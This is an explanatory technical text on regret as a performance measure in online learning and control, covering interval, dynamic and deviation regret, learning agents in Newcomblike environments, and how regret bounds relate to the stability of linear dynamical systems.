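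Adaptive regret is less informative about short periods. For general convex losses, the bound in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) grows as √(T log³ T), which is about 51,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. An agent could do as badly as possible for 50,000 steps in a row without violating it. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) introduced a stricter measure, with a separate limit for each interval length. Regret over an interval of τ steps is at most about √τ log T, which becomes informative after about 190 steps in the same run, again ignoring constants. A bandit agent cannot achieve that guarantee, because it sees only the reward from the lever it pulls and may not notice when another lever temporarily becomes better.

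*Dynamic regret* goes further and compares the agent with the best choice at every step. This is the comparison with the full sequence of colours, and no guesser can keep it low if the colours are random. What is achievable depends on how much the best choice moves. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of the form

R_T ≤ c₀ + c₁ Σₜ ‖ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁‖ + c₂ Σₜ ‖wₜ‖,

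where ηₜ tracks the best setting at step t, wₜ is an outside disturbance, and the c's are constants. The first sum is called the path length. If the best setting for a heater changes by 2 degrees once in 1,000 steps, the path length is 2. If it jumps up or down by 1 degree at every step, the path length is about 1,000 and the bound grows in proportion to T. *Online convex optimization for data-driven control of dynamical systems* (2022) concludes that low regret is impossible when the costs vary too frequently. Steady disturbances also make the bound linear, however still the target is.

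Dynamic regret covers both slow drift and rare jumps, but a designer has to know roughly how much the environment will change for the bound to be informative. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) returns to a fixed comparison policy for this reason, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the particular run.

Neither regret on every interval nor dynamic regret accounts for an environment that reacts to the agent. Hazan and Seshadhri assume that changes in the environment don't depend on what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better reply to each of the partner's moves. If we take the partner's moves as given, an agent that always defects therefore has zero regret on every interval and zero dynamic regret.

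### Environments that respond to the policy itself

Sometimes the environment responds to what an agent is disposed to do before the agent acts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front of them. The experiment did not measure how drivers treat a car they know to be careful.

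The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. Someone who can predict the person's policy has filled the closed box only if the person will leave the second one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the second box always contains 5.

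| Agent's probability of taking one box | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes pays 5 more in every row, but the best policy is to take one. If regret is calculated by comparing actions with the predictor's behaviour held fixed, an agent that always takes both boxes has no regret, and an agent that always takes one has a regret of 5 at every step. Comparing whole policies reverses the ranking, because over 100 steps the agent that takes both boxes earns 500 and could have earned 1,000 by always taking one.

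Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate, as many common learning algorithms do. They prove that if such an agent's policy settles down and its estimates are accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it only takes actions that are best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy for an agent that keeps exploring is to take both boxes. The agent therefore ends up with half the best achievable reward, no matter how much experience it gets.

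Some agents never settle on a policy. In another puzzle, a person chooses between two cities to avoid Death, who can predict their policy. The best policy is to pick each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't do this, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which agents fail to converge even though their action probabilities change more smoothly with their estimates. But they expect most real situations to depend only partly on the agent's policy, and some of their agents learn the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities.

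These results are a stronger objection to learning by comparing actions than to total regret. Bell and colleagues show that a best policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, so total regret is still well defined, and it detects the failure. But an agent can't estimate total regret by occasionally trying another action.

### Starting the comparison from where the agent is

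Some researchers want to drop the best policy as a standard. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents in a world much bigger than they are. Such an agent can't represent the best policy, and must keep learning because the world keeps looking different. No one can reset the world to find out what another policy would have earned. A high average reward may only mean that the agent happened to end up in a part of the world where rewards are high.

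Their replacement, *deviation regret*, starts a new comparison at every step, from the history the agent actually has. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with a fixed one. Let σ be the agent's own learning rule, φ(σ) the same rule with the change applied, hₜ₋₁ the history before step t, and Gₜ the discounted reward over the next H steps. Then

ρ_T(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] ).

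A well-adapted agent is one for which this average goes to zero, or below it, for every deviation in some chosen set.

In their example, an agent begins in state 2, where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in state 1 gives 1 per step, and switching between the states gives −10. With a discount factor of 1/2, an agent that never leaves state 2 gets a discounted total of 4. If the agent has explored and is now in state 1, staying there is worth 2, while switching back is worth −10 + 4/2 = −8, so it should stay. Policy regret still compares it with an agent that never left state 2. Elelimy and colleagues see little sense in this comparison, since the agent can no longer do anything about having left. With a discount factor above 11/12, switching back would give the higher total, and deviation regret would include the loss from staying in state 1.

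Deviation regret accounts for how the environment reacts over the next H steps. In the prisoner's dilemma with H = 10 and no discounting, an agent that always defects could gain 26 at any point by cooperating for the next ten rounds, so its deviation regret is 26, although its external regret is zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation when an opponent adapts. Elelimy and colleagues think their own measure can be clearly interpreted as how much the agent would prefer to have changed its policy in the situations it actually met.

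But like the summed value gap and asymptotic optimality, the measure does not penalize an agent for getting into a bad state, because it restarts the comparison from wherever the agent has ended up. Elelimy and colleagues reply that H can grow slowly over the run, which gives an agent a reason to leave a bad state if it can, and that an agent that cannot leave is doing the best it can. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to know whether an agent is still adapting, but it does not help someone who wants the agent to avoid bad states.

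They also accept that deviation regret can't rank agents, because different agents meet different situations. Suppose an uninformed first choice commits an agent to endless games of either rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or Go against a strong player. Total reward will mostly reflect that first choice. Deviation regret reflects how well each agent learned the game it ended up in, but doesn't show which agent is better.

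Their experiment shows that the measure can rule out some explanations for a fall in reward. They removed the resets from a standard simulated swimming task and trained ten agents for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All ten learned to swim for a while, but all had stopped learning by about 20 million steps. The fall in reward was obvious without the measure. But the researchers had saved earlier versions of each agent's network, and after the collapse the best of these would almost always have earned more reward from the same position. So the agents had not become trapped, and their networks could represent a better policy.

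Estimating deviation regret without such experiments takes a lot of data. The proposed method reweights the agent's experience according to how likely the changed policy would be to produce it. If the agent takes each action with a probability of at least 10 per cent and H is 10, a single stretch of experience can have a weight of up to ten billion. The theorem guarantees that the estimate eventually becomes accurate, but with weights this large, that could take impractically long.

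*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still uses regret but measures it against a lower standard. The designer chooses a *learning target*, which is information the agent should try to acquire, and compares the agent with one that already has it. In prediction problems, an agent that makes the best use of its experience has average regret over T steps of at most the target's information content divided by T. For a 100-bit target, that is at most 0.1 bits per step over 1,000 steps. A small target makes low regret easier to reach, but low regret then means less because the agent is being compared with one that knows less.

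### Regret and stability

In control engineering, regret against a well-informed comparison policy can guarantee something that engineers have always wanted from a robust system. A system is asymptotically stable if it returns to its resting point when nothing disturbs it. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study systems of the form

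xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the controller's input and w is a disturbance. The disturbances may follow any pattern, even a hostile one, as long as each stays below a fixed size. The controller sets its input in proportion to the state, u = −Kx. The comparison is with the best inputs in hindsight, chosen with full knowledge of all the disturbances and costs.

They prove that if A, B and K don't change over time, the system is asymptotically stable if and only if regret grows no faster than in proportion to T. This linear bound on regret is informative because the cost grows with the square of the state and has no upper limit, whereas in a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy meets the bound.

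Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and at each step the controller multiplies it by F and a disturbance then adds 1. If F is 0.5, the state approaches 2, and the squared states add up to about 393 over 100 steps. If F is 1, the state reaches 100 and the squares add up to about 338,000. If F is 1.1, the state itself reaches about 138,000. The cost of the best inputs in hindsight grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T, so if a controller's cost grows faster than T, its regret does too.

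The proof needs two conditions that affect the choice of comparison. First, some stabilising controller must exist, and the comparison policy must be able to do at least as well. Otherwise the controller and the comparison policy could both be unstable and regret could still be small. Second, the cost function must penalise every large state. Karapetyan and colleagues show that discounting breaks this second condition. If a disturbance makes the state grow by 10 per cent per step and the discount factor is 0.8, the discounted squared state shrinks by about 3 per cent per step. The total cost stays finite while the state grows without limit, so regret does not reveal the instability.

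For systems that change over time, linear regret still implies stability under some further conditions, but stability alone does not imply linear regret. Stability also does not guarantee that the state stays small. With F = 0.99 in the example, the system is stable and has linear regret, but a constant disturbance of 1 eventually pushes the state to 100. An engineer who needs the state to stay below 10 has to check that separately. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) builds such limits into a controller that minimises regret and replans at every step. It proves that, from suitable starting states, the system always stays within its limits and returns to rest when the disturbances stop.

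Karapetyan and colleagues left open the case of controllers that learn as they go. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves sublinear regret for one such controller, in systems that may be nonlinear. The average squared input and output therefore stay bounded, and the average squared tracking error falls to the level of the unavoidable noise. Single peaks may still grow during the run, as long as their squares grow more slowly than T.
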